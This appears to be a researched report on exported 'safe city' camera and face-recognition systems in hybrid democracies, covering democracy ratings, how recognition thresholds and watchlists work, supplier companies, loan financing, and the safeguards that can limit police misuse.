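# Exported safe city surveillance systems and the safeguards that limit their misuse in hybrid democracies

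## What is a safe city package, and what is a hybrid democracy?

A safe city package combines cameras, recognition software, a network, storage and a police control room into one system, which a supplier sells to a government for policing public places. Ghana bought one in two phases. In 2012 its government signed a $176 million contract with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology for 800 street cameras. A 2018 contract added 8,400 more. According to *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023), the project also included 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a larger data centre, a backup data centre, a network to carry the video, and software to analyse it. The sites include Accra, the regional capitals and the country's ports of entry.

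The first contract cost $220,000 per camera. The second phase, financed with $200 million from the Export-Import Bank of China and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana, cost about $28,000 per camera. No ordinary street camera costs $220,000, so the first contract presumably paid for much of the system behind the cameras. Once that system is in place, adding cameras is comparatively cheap.

### What belongs to the package

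The command centre turns a camera network into a police tool. Officers there watch the feeds, receive alerts and emergency calls, and send out patrols. Many of the alerts come from software that compares faces or number plates with a watchlist, the set of people or vehicles the police want to find. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviewed Huawei's product descriptions for *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) and found that they also included crowd monitoring, noise detection, abandoned object detection and even social media monitoring. Not all buyers take every feature, and an agreement may cover an entire country or a single private development, so two cities that both have a "safe city" may own quite different systems.

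Some vendors say "smart city" instead, which is confusing because the term also covers services unrelated to policing. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* includes traffic management, energy-efficient buildings, water and waste systems and health care under the term, along with face recognition. The idea of safe cities originated outside China. Africa Portal's *The City Surveillance State* (2023), a briefing on Johannesburg, traces it to the computer statistics tools that US police began using to fight crime in the 1990s.

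News stories about safe city systems often also mention phone spyware, internet filtering and national identity databases, none of which needs street cameras. Phone spyware breaks into a chosen person's device and reads what is on it. Internet filtering blocks websites or whole platforms. A national identity database stores names, and often fingerprints or faces, for most of a population. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, 2023) separates safe city systems from internet interception, mobile interception, social media surveillance and biometric identification. This division is useful because evidence about one technology is not evidence about another. For example, Nepal's government set off an uprising when it banned 26 social media platforms in September 2025 (EIU, *Democracy Index 2025*, 2026). The ban was digital repression, meaning the use of digital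 tools to monitor, censor or punish political activity, but it is not evidence about what cameras do.

The systems can be linked, though, and the link to an identity database matters most. A camera alone records a face but not a name. Heidi Swart, a researcher and journalist interviewed by the US military magazine ADF for *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026), points out that a population register supplies the name, and that stored footage then shows a person's movements over time. A watchlist of a few hundred wanted suspects becomes, in effect, a watchlist of everybody. The purchase of cameras does not necessarily mean that a country has made this link.

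### Regimes on the borderline

A hybrid democracy is a state where contested elections can change the government but courts, parliament, regulators or the press check the executive only weakly. Zambia is a fair example. Freedom House's *Zambia* (2026) describes regular multiparty elections and democratic transfers of power, along with heavy legal and practical obstacles for opposition parties and restrictive laws on online speech. Such a state has institutions that could restrain a police camera network, and sometimes they act. Safeguards are the domestic laws, institutions and practices that can prevent, stop, expose or remedy misuse. The main question about them is how often, and under what conditions, these institutions act.

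No index uses exactly the category "hybrid democracy". Polity, a dataset often used in conflict research, scores a country's institutions from −10 to +10 by how it chooses its executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is. The score does not include civil liberties. Polity classes countries that score between −5 and +5 as "anocracies".

*Freedom in the World 2026*, by the US non-profit Freedom House, gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators. Civil liberties account for 60 of the 100 possible points and political rights for 40. The two totals together determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

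The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores countries out of ten on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties, then averages the scores. The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026) reports that the EIU classes countries above 8 as full democracies, those between 6 and 8 as flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 as "hybrid regimes", and those below 4 as authoritarian. The hybrid regime category differs from hybrid democracy because it includes states where elections cannot realistically remove the government.

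V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but lacks sufficient freedom of expression and association or sufficiently fair voting. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy adds legislative and judicial constraints on the executive, protection of civil liberties and equality before the law. V-Dem therefore uses checks on the executive to separate liberal from electoral democracies, but not to separate democracies from autocracies. Its electoral democracy is close to a hybrid democracy, although in 2025 the class also included the United States, Britain and Canada.

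V-Dem is also the most open about doubtful cases. Because expert judgements carry error, Nord and colleagues mark a country as "grey zone" when its confidence interval crosses the boundary between two classes. In 2025, 13 countries classed as electoral democracies might have been autocracies, including Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia, and eight classed as electoral autocracies might have been democracies, including Mexico and Zambia. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between classes arbitrary, since the underlying scores are continuous.

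Much of the disagreement between democracy indices comes from what they measure. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) places Uganda (4.49) above Nigeria (4.16), although Nigeria's elections have changed its government and Uganda's have not. The two countries have identical scores for the functioning of government and for participation, and Nigeria is well ahead on elections, 5.17 to 3.42, but Uganda scores higher on political culture, 6.88 to 3.75. Without that category the order reverses, with Nigeria averaging 4.26 and Uganda 3.90. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* gives Zambia and Malaysia the same 22 points for political rights and the same 31 for civil liberties, yet the EIU puts Malaysia at 7.11 and Zambia at 5.73, which places them in different regime categories.

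Ratings can also change sharply from one year to the next. For 2024, the EIU ranked Mauritius 20th and classed it as a full democracy, while V-Dem placed it on the autocratic side of the line between democracy and autocracy, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. A year later, V-Dem placed Mauritius among the highest-rated electoral democracies, and Mexico had moved to the autocratic side. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, so some of these changes may reflect revisions to old scores rather than political change.

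These distinctions matter when the research question is which regimes buy surveillance. *Chinese Exports of Digital Technologies and Standards* (2023), a chapter in *China's Chance to Lead*, finds that electoral autocracies, including Malaysia, are the major recipients of Chinese smart city exports. V-Dem now classifies Malaysia as a democracy, but only just. Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* finds relatively little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of the technology. The two studies use different data, but the classification of a few borderline countries can also affect such a result.

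The table gives ratings for the ten main case countries and two autocracies. A plus or minus sign after V-Dem's class means the country could also belong to the next class up or down.

| Country | EIU, 2024 | V-Dem, 2025 | Freedom House, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5.05, hybrid | Electoral democracy − | 49, Partly Free |
| Zambia | 5.73, hybrid | Electoral autocracy + | 53, Partly Free |
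| Nigeria | 4.16, hybrid | Electoral democracy − | 44, Partly Free |
| Ecuador | 5.24, hybrid | Electoral democracy | 64, Partly Free |
| Mexico | 5.32, hybrid | Electoral autocracy + | 58, Partly Free |
| Philippines | 6.63, flawed | Electoral autocracy | 58, Partly Free |
| Malaysia | 7.11, flawed | Electoral democracy − | 53, Partly Free |
| Mauritius | 8.23, full | Electoral democracy + | 87, Free |
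| Brazil | 6.49, flawed | Electoral democracy + | 73, Free |
| Argentina | 6.51, flawed | Electoral democracy | 85, Free |
| Uganda | 4.49, hybrid | Electoral autocracy | 33, Not Free |
| Myanmar | 0.96, authoritarian | Closed autocracy | 4, Not Free |

None of the twelve changed EIU category in 2025, although the Philippines' score fell to 6.31 (BusinessWorld, *Philippines slides in EIU democracy ranking*, 2026). Most of the ten governments bought their first systems in the 2010s, and Freedom House gave each of the ten the same status throughout that decade as it does now. However, a country's Freedom House score can fall by many points without changing its status.

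The hybrid democracies in this report are Kenya, Zambia, Nigeria, Ecuador, Mexico, the Philippines and Malaysia. Malaysia is the most debatable, since the EIU scores it above Brazil and Argentina overall, but surveillance threatens civil liberties, and Malaysia's civil liberties score (5.88) is lower than Brazil's (6.76) and Argentina's (8.53). Mauritius, Brazil and Argentina are included as comparisons, to show whether some safeguards work only in stronger democracies. Uganda, and Myanmar since its 2021 coup, are autocracies and serve as contrasts. Uganda holds elections and the EIU classifies it as "hybrid", but the EIU's latest report describes arbitrary arrests of opposition members before the January 2026 election and a long-standing regime that relies on coercion.

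### The liberties at stake, and four kinds of claim

Cameras can harm civil liberties in several ways. Recording people reduces their privacy even if nobody looks at the footage. Software can also mistake a passer-by for someone on a watchlist, which can lead to a wrongful arrest. Roberts notes that such errors disproportionately affect people with black or brown skin. An accurate system, however, is more dangerous to freedom of assembly and expression than an inaccurate one. If it correctly identifies everyone at a rally, the government has a list of its opponents, and people who expect this may stay at home. This harm is the hardest to document because there is no record of protests that did not take place.

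Writing on safe cities often conflates four claims: that a government bought a system, that the system works, that someone misused it, and that it changed civil liberties in the country. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with an editor of a report on 11 African countries, is an example. The spending it cites, over $2 billion, is evidence of purchases but cannot establish the misuse alleged in the title.

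Purchase is the easiest of the four to prove because contracts, loan agreements and tenders leave records. However, the "agreements" that CSIS counted include memoranda of understanding, which may not lead to a purchase.

To judge whether a safe city system works, someone other than the seller needs to test whether it identifies the right people and whether crime falls as a result. CSIS quotes a presentation in which Huawei claims that an unnamed "XX Safe City" cut violent crime by 15 percent and raised citizen satisfaction from 60.2 to 98.3 percent. The presentation gives no place, period or data, so readers can't check these figures.

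Showing misuse requires a specific case, with details of who was watched, on whose orders, and under what rule. It also requires some reason to think that the person was identified through the cameras and not through an informer or a seized phone. The rule is often the weakest part of the case. Function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than those approved, may break no law if the law never stated a purpose. In the five African countries that Roberts and colleagues studied, the constitutions guarantee privacy, but people harmed by the system have no legal mechanism for appeal or recourse. A lack of court judgments against the police in such places is therefore weak evidence of good conduct.

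The most ambitious claim is that adoption changed civil liberties. Testing it requires comparing adopters over time and with similar countries that did not buy, while accounting for the possibility that governments already turning repressive are more likely to buy. Brookings states that "we do not yet know" whether the technology goes on to erode democratic institutions or civil liberties. The usual measures are also coarse. V-Dem's principal investigators found no statistically significant change in the liberal democracy scores of 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. Police could use a camera network to harass a few hundred activists in one city, and the national score might not change.

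## How does a city camera network identify a person?

A city camera network identifies a person by comparing a face in its video with photographs already labeled with names. Software does the comparing, but people choose whose photographs go on the watchlist, how close a match must be and who sees the results. Each of these choices can allow misuse, and most have a technical control that would limit it.

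### From the camera to the alert

Recognition works only when the face is large and sharp enough, reasonably well lit, and turned roughly towards the lens. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) calls these conditions a "capture envelope". Grother, who tests such software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a bad image can cause missed matches, but a tiny face, 32 by 24 pixels for example, can also score highly against the wrong person.

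Street cameras often hang high above people who are looking elsewhere, so recognition is unreliable for many of the faces they capture. The first decision is therefore which cameras should run it. Engineers can switch recognition off on individual cameras, such as one outside a party headquarters, and can set cameras to black out private windows and doorways.

Software then finds each face in the picture, straightens it and passes it to a neural network, which converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Two pictures of the same person should produce more similar templates than pictures of different people. A deletion rule has to cover templates as well as pictures, because police can still use the templates to find people after the pictures are deleted.

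The system compares the new template with those of every face on the watchlist. The most important decision is probably who may add a face, since the comparison works just as well for a journalist as for a murder suspect. A well-designed system requires every entry to have a case number, a stated reason and a second officer's approval, and it removes each entry on a set date. Expiry dates also reduce honest mistakes, since a correct match with an outdated or mistaken warrant still leads to a wrongful stop. Such faulty records contributed to the wrongful detentions in Buenos Aires.

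Each comparison gives a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the command centre receives an alert with both pictures. NIST warns against reading these scores as probabilities. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 percent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Scales also differ between products. London's police set their threshold at 0.64, while Essex Police, which has a different supplier, uses 55.

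Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. A city that accepts the vendor's default leaves that policy to the vendor. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force instead commissioned two independent tests and then asked the national police scientific adviser to interpret them. He advised against going below 50 except in exceptional need, because false alerts would rise, and against going above 55, because more offenders would pass unnoticed. The technical control is that only a few named people can change the threshold, and the system records every change.

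### One million faces

Suppose 1,000,000 faces pass the cameras in a day and 50 of them belong to wanted people. The system detects 80 percent of the wanted people and falsely flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It gives 40 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 4 percent of alerts are right. Most are wrong because wanted people are so rare in the crowd. A vendor could truthfully call the same system 99.9 percent accurate, because it handles 99.9 percent of all the faces correctly.

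Raising the threshold removes false alerts much faster than true ones, at least over the range tested by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests of software from Corsight, an Israeli company, on video of 401 actors and police cadets walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. The table applies the laboratory's rates for a watchlist of 18,000 faces to the same invented crowd.

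| Threshold | Wanted people found, of 50 | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 47 | about 1,200 | 4% |
| 50 | 46 | about 530 | 8% |
| 55 | 45 | about 180 | 20% |
| 60 | 43 | about 50 | 46% |

When the threshold is raised from 45 to 60, the system misses four more wanted people but falsely matches more than a thousand fewer others. The lower rows are rough estimates because the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts at threshold 55 and two at 60.

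The National Physical Laboratory expects false alerts to rise in proportion to the number of faces on the watchlist, since each passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it. At threshold 55, a list of 180,000 would give the invented crowd about 1,700 false alerts, and by the same rule a list of 1.8 million would give about 17,000. This makes a national identity register a very poor live watchlist. Police can avoid this problem by searching the register for one face at a time and reviewing the closest matches.

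False matches give protesters little protection when many of them are on a watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people attend an opposition rally and 500 of them are on a watchlist of activists. If the system again recognizes 80 percent of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, it gives 400 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 98 percent of the alerts are correct. The same software was nearly useless for finding 50 fugitives among a million people, but it works well here because a much larger share of the people scanned are on the watchlist.

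The false alert rate in the field can be far lower than the invented 0.1 percent. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), London's public log of its live face recognition, lists the place, watchlist size, threshold, alerts and outcome of every deployment. Its entries for January to June 2026 add up to about 3.0 million faces and 1,670 alerts. Officers confirmed 10 of the alerts as false, or about one for every 300,000 faces. However, the log cannot show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

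London's conditions also favour accurate identification. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* explains that deployments typically use a dedicated van, and that the force first tried fixed cameras in a pilot that began in October 2025. Officers choose a busy spot, stay for a few hours and check each alert on the scene. A permanent network of several thousand cameras, many of them badly placed for capturing faces, could be much less accurate.

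Britain's railway police had a similar false alert rate in a pilot that scanned over 330,000 faces, but the only alert was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Either almost nobody on the watchlist used those stations during the pilot, or the system missed those who did.

### Good photographs, street video and different groups of people

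With good photographs, face recognition is close to perfect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested software from Cognitec, a German company, on a set of about 180,000 reference pictures. The software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Most of the search pictures showed a sharp face turned towards the camera.

Street video is harder, and results vary widely between tests. In the Corsight evaluation, the software found 89 percent of listed people at threshold 55, ranging from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another in Piccadilly Circus. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. In a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors, the Essex system found only 50.7 percent at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight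 live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Differences in conditions probably explain much of the gap, though the software may also have changed between the tests. A government therefore cannot tell from a laboratory figure alone how well its own cameras perform.

Accuracy also depends on the age of the software. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same video. The miss rate fell from 26 to 1 percent for one set of public-space footage and from 35 to 5 percent for a concourse. In news footage, where people rarely face the camera, the best 2024 algorithm still missed 20 percent. Many safe city packages date from the 2010s, so a city that never updated its software may have a miss rate much closer to the 2015 figures.

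Error rates also differ between groups. In the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match in 0.04 percent of cases for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9 percent. Raising the threshold can reduce this unequal treatment, but the software then misses more of the people who are in the database. At 0.9, there were no false matches for any group, but the software found only 92 percent of the people in the database.

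The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups in Corsight's false alerts at threshold 55, and judged the software equitable at that setting. But only three of the volunteers had any false alerts at 55, too few to reveal a difference. At threshold 40, which produced many more false alerts, the rate against a list of 180,000 was 10.2 percent for Black women and 0.2 percent for white women.

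London has the same difficulty with small numbers. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged over a year were Black, and that the police called the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If a third of them were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 300 times.

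Police could still treat groups unequally even if false match rates were equal. In the Cambridge experiment, the Essex system recognised Black participants on the watchlist more often than participants from other ethnic groups. If police put more people from one group on the list, better recognition of that group adds to the number of stops even when every match is correct.

Grother reports a more troubling result for countries that import these systems. At one fixed threshold, one algorithm mistakes two different men aged 20 to 35 for the same person once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, once in 2,600 if both were born in Mexico, and once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. A threshold that suits Warsaw would thus produce about 15 times as many false matches per comparison in Accra. These gaps vary between algorithms, so a buyer needs to test the system on its own population,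 with its own cameras, before it sets a threshold.

### Review and dispatch

An operator should compare the two pictures before sending a patrol. People tend to overestimate how well they can do this. Grother says software now far outperforms humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially humans who are tired, hurried or untrained. Human reviewers are still useful for ruling out a match, since they can spot a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures.

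Human review matters most when police search without a minimum similarity score. The software then always returns its closest candidates, even if the right person is not in the database, so the reviewer is the only protection against a false match. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey as failures of the whole process, both software and humans.

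Harm at this step depends on what officers are allowed to do in response to an alert. The South East Londoner reports that officers in London held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Britain's written rules for searches of the national police database are stricter. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must both check a match, and that police must look for other evidence before acting on it. Software can enforce part of this by blocking dispatch until a named reviewer has recorded a decision and a reason.

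### Stored sightings and number plates

The software records each match. In the Corsight test, it saved the time, the source video, the filmed face, the matching picture, the identity and the score. A series of these records shows where a person has been. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false match also records the listed person at a place they may never have visited.

The main decision is how long to keep the data. Essex Police's policy is to delete a person's facial data immediately if they are not on the watchlist. Sims's article on live facial recognition by the London and South Wales police describes the same practice, and a 24-hour limit on keeping data about matches. Backup copies need the same limits as the originals. Automatic deletion is a stronger control than telling staff to delete data, because someone has to change a setting to keep the data, and the system can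 record that change.

Number-plate recognition involves less guesswork. A camera photographs the plate, software reads the characters, and the system checks them against a watchlist of vehicles. The software can misread a character, criminals can copy a plate, and the registered owner may not be driving. Otherwise, police can use the plate to find the person's name and address in the vehicle register, without needing a photograph of them.

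Plate readers commonly record every vehicle that passes, whether or not it is on a watchlist. For example, four readers might record one car near the same housing estate every night, near a union office on Tuesday evenings, and once outside a clinic. No single record reveals much, but together they suggest where the driver lives, the driver's politics and perhaps a health problem. Police can also list all the cars that were near two opposition meetings. If the system deletes its data after a day, they can do this only for very recent meetings, but a year of data lets them look up people who were not under suspicion when the cameras recorded them.

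### Searching the past

In a retrospective search, police run the comparison after the event. They may have a picture of an unknown person, from a shop camera or a phone, and search for the name. British forces do this about 25,000 times a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office. Police may instead have the name and photograph already and search stored street footage to find out where that person went. This second kind of search can reconstruct months of movements, even if the person was not on a live watchlist at the time.

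Some newer products search footage by written description instead of by face or number plate. An officer types a description, such as "man in a yellow shirt carrying a banner", and a model trained on pictures and text together returns the clips that fit best. By 2025 the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua were advertising this as AcuSeek and WizSeek, and the US companies Flock Safety and Verkada were selling comparable tools. Such a search could pick out everyone in party colours or religious dress. The supplier can block some terms that would allow this, and the system can save the exact words of each query for an auditor.

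All of this makes function creep technically easy, because an administrator only has to add a new category to the watchlist or lengthen the retention period. Central storage makes it easier still. Once camera footage, plate records and identity data are on one platform, the same tools can search for a stolen car or a critic's friends. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* describes Chinese "city brains" that combine many streams of data to track what is happening across a city.

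A separate decision determines which agencies receive the feed, and the public may never learn of it. In Ecuador, for example, the intelligence service received video from cameras that the government had presented as an emergency response system. Giving each agency its own account can limit this sharing. So can a rule that the command centre releases particular clips on written request and gives no other agency a permanent connection.

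An access log records who searched, when, for what, and under which case number. It does not stop an improper search, but it makes one traceable, which may deter officers who know about it. London's public log shows the public how often the cameras raised alerts, but not who searched for whom. A city can have either log without the other. The people who run the system can usually switch off every control in this section, so an access log protects the public only if officers cannot edit it and somebody outside the police holds a copy and reads it.

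## Who sells these systems, and who pays for them?

Chinese companies supply most of the safe city packages in Africa, and they compete with European, US and local firms in Latin America and Southeast Asia. Governments often borrow most of the purchase price, in many cases from a Chinese state bank that requires them to buy from a Chinese supplier. The choice of seller affects the risk of misuse because the seller's engineers usually install the watchlist software and the access logs, and a confidential contract can keep an auditor from finding out what they installed.

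### How many systems have companies sold?

CSIS searched public sources in English and Chinese up to September 2019 and found 73 Huawei safe city agreements in 52 countries. In a press release, Huawei (2016) claimed to have safe city systems in 100 cities in 30 countries, and a year later it claimed more than 200 cities in over 80 countries.

The number of cities can easily exceed the number of agreements, because one agreement may cover several cities. The difference in countries is harder to explain. Huawei may count customers who bought only a police radio network or a few servers, while CSIS could count only public deals, so its figure is probably too low. Part of the increase between Huawei's two claims may also come from geography, since the 2016 figure covered the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, and the later one included Europe.

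CSIS found that 44 percent of the agreements were in countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free and 27 percent in countries rated Not Free. In Freedom House's 2019 edition, 30 percent of all countries were Partly Free and 26 percent Not Free. Huawei's agreements were unusually common in Partly Free countries, the category that includes most hybrid democracies, and about as common in Not Free countries as one would expect by chance.

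Counts for Africa differ too. CSIS lists nine African countries that use Chinese smart city surveillance. The Hoover Institution counts 12 countries with a safe city in sub-Saharan Africa alone, and *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (Jili, 2025) counts 16 African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology. A March 2026 report by the British Institute of Development Studies (IDS) covers 11 countries, all supplied by Chinese companies, according to Nyabiage in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*. Seven of the 11 are missing from the CSIS list, including Nigeria, the biggest spender. The CSIS and IDS lists together cover 16 countries, but neither includes Cameroon, where AidData, a US research lab that tracks Chinese lending, records a Bank of China loan for a project with 1,500 cameras.

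*Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) attributes such differences to the researchers' definitions, purposes, methods and dates. Economists studying whether unrest leads governments to import surveillance AI use a dataset of 1,636 deals. It is larger than any of these counts partly because it isn't limited to one company or to complete packages. None of these numbers measures how many systems are working today.

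### What the $2 billion figure measures

IDS estimates that the 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) breaks this down into $470 million for Nigeria, $456 million for Mauritius, $219 million for Kenya, $210 million for Zambia, $189 million for Uganda, and smaller sums for four others. The researchers think the real total is higher because governments often keep this spending secret, two of the countries had no figures, and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete (Inter Press Service, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*).

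These are good reasons to think IDS missed some of the money, but the sums it did find do not all measure the same thing. Senegal's figure works out at $334,000 per smart camera and Egypt's at less than $10,000, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by differences in equipment.

The $470 million that IDS reports for Nigeria appears to be the price of a 2010 contract. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit* reports that Nigeria agreed that year to pay ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, that amount for a national police communications system. The system included a phone network with capacity for 1.5 million lines, video conferencing, police databases, an emergency call system and about 2,000 solar-powered cameras. TechAfrica News (2026) also connects the IDS figure to this project. IDS describes the money as spending on face and number-plate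 recognition, but much of it must have paid for telephones and radio masts. The 10,000 smart cameras that IDS counts in Nigeria presumably include later purchases, whose cost may be missing from the total.

The Mauritian figure has a different problem, because most of the money is still unspent. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project* describes two 20-year leases that the police signed in December 2017, one for $410 million and one for $46 million. They add up to the $456 million that IDS reports as spending. Even if the annual payments had started on the day of signing, Mauritius would have paid less than half of that total by March 2026.

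The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*, from 2023, puts Zambia's spending on Chinese safe city systems at over $250 million, about $40 million more than the institute's 2026 report does. The 2026 figure matches a contract with ZTE, and the 2023 figure may also include other loans for cameras in Lusaka. The $1 billion a year in the 2023 title is not comparable with the 2026 report's total, because Roberts and colleagues also counted spending on phone and internet interception.

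The $2 billion is therefore best understood as the approximate value of known contracts, some old and some only partly paid. It doesn't measure how much face recognition the 11 governments own.

### Chinese suppliers

Huawei and ZTE typically supply the network, the data centre and the command centre. Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest surveillance companies, specialise in cameras and video analysis software. China National Electronics Import & Export Corporation (CEIEC), a subsidiary of a state-owned defence contractor, acts as a general contractor and buys much of the equipment from others.

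Huawei's project in Mauritius included 4,000 smart cameras, a command centre, 500 radio handsets, 500 vehicle radios and 4,500 smartphones for the police. ZTE supplied Nigeria and won the contract for Lusaka. TechAfrica News names Hikvision as another contractor in Nigeria. Dahua has built complete platforms in Peru, according to Peterson and Hoffman.

CEIEC's largest known project in Latin America is ECU-911, Ecuador's emergency response and surveillance system. AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* describes 16 regional centres and about 4,300 cameras, many of them from Huawei. CEIEC then built a smaller system in Bolivia. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan* records that the Bolivian system's first phase gave the police a command centre in La Paz, with 32 consoles monitoring 620 cameras there and in neighbouring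 El Alto.

These companies succeed partly because their prices are low. CSIS reports that Chinese subsidies allow Huawei and ZTE to charge 30 to 40 percent less than Western competitors, though it does not compare the prices of particular systems. Peterson and Hoffman add that Chinese companies in Latin America have offered equipment at a discount or for free, which prepares the market for later sales. After Ecuador bought ECU-911, the Chinese embassy agreed to donate another $15.4 million in goods for it.

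### European, US and Israeli suppliers

One of the largest systems in Latin America comes mainly from Thales, a French defence and electronics company. Thales won a three-year, $460 million contract for Mexico City's Ciudad Segura ("safe city") system, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Mexico Orders $460M ‘Ciudad Segura’ System from Thales*. ID World Magazine's *Capturing One Vision* reports that the order included 8,080 street cameras (80 percent of them with video analysis), 255 number-plate cameras, 380 gunshot sensors, four unmanned aircraft, five regional command centres and a central one. Thales' *Mexico City* announced a later contract for 7,000 more cameras.

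Mexico City bought nearly everything that critics associate with Chinese safe cities. Its original contract cost about $57,000 per street camera, while the loan for Ecuador's ECU-911 came to about $56,000 per camera. The systems differ too much for a fair comparison, but these figures don't support the idea that the Chinese system was much cheaper.

Other European companies are more prominent as makers of components. Peterson and Hoffman name Bosch of Germany and Axis Communications of Sweden among the leading producers. A camera from either can send video to a command centre that another company built.

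The US company IBM supplied a much smaller system to Davao, a city in the southern Philippines. IBM announced in June 2012 that its Intelligent Operations Center would let the city's public safety command centre monitor events in real time from one dashboard. The Intercept (2019) reports that the plan also included video analytics and patrol vehicles with satellite tracking. MindaNews gives the cost as 128 million pesos, about $3 million at the time.

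Davao already had a grave human rights record. Less than two months after the announcement, the Philippine Commission on Human Rights condemned the city's authorities for fostering a climate of impunity over a series of killings. IBM, a US company, was willing to sell police technology to a city with that record, though the sale is not evidence that anyone used its system in the killings.

IBM later responded to allegations about its surveillance sales by saying that it had not supplied technology to the centre since 2012 and had never supplied face recognition for it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the centre's opening in June 2013 and with an IBM representative's promise, quoted in The Philippine Star (2013), that the company would continue to support Davao's vision. IBM may have delivered its software in 2012 and left the city to finish the installation. Honeywell, another US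 company, has sold a safe city package for use in Egypt, according to IDS.

Israeli sales are harder to trace, partly because some Israeli companies sell software that other companies build into their own systems. AgentVi, an Israeli maker of video analytics, was on Huawei's 2016 list of safe city partners, so a government that bought a Huawei package could have received Israeli software without contracting with an Israeli company. Oosto, another Israeli company, exports recognition technology and supplies surveillance equipment to checkpoints in the West Bank. In the IDS study of 11 African countries, Israel, the US, France and Spain each had companies supplying one country, while South Korea and Russia each had companies supplying three.

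### One system, many companies

A "Chinese" system can involve companies from several countries. Besides AgentVi, Huawei's list of partners includes the US-based security company Tyco, Denmark's Milestone, Germany's SAP, the consulting firm Accenture and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company. In Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital, the authorities use 335 Huawei cameras, but Huawei denies developing the software that recognises faces and number plates in their footage. When different companies make the cameras, write the software and assemble the system, each can blame another for a false match or an unauthorised search.

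A local company often does most of the physical work. Telmex, a Mexican telecoms company, installed almost 15,000 cameras for Mexico City, according to Thales. Telecoms companies suit this work because they already have the cables, power and maintenance crews that a citywide camera network needs.

Local companies can also lead a project. A Mexican security contractor and Chihuahua state officials began work on a 20-storey surveillance tower in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. EFF, a US digital rights group, describes the tower as the hub of a network that will reach 13 cities. The plan includes sending intelligence to Austin, Texas. A ban on Chinese or US suppliers would not necessarily stop such a project, because the contractor could buy its cameras elsewhere.

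These arrangements make it hard to establish who controls the data. The government of Mauritius said the police would keep the recordings, but police officers testified in a court case that Mauritius Telecom held them. The company replied that the recordings were at the Government Online Centre, a public data centre under the technology ministry. Someone who wanted to see a recording or have it deleted might have had to ask all three organisations.

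### How a loan pays for a package

The borrower must spend a tied loan on goods or services from the lender's country or a named supplier. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the IDS researchers' example of a $250 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) that requires the borrower to buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

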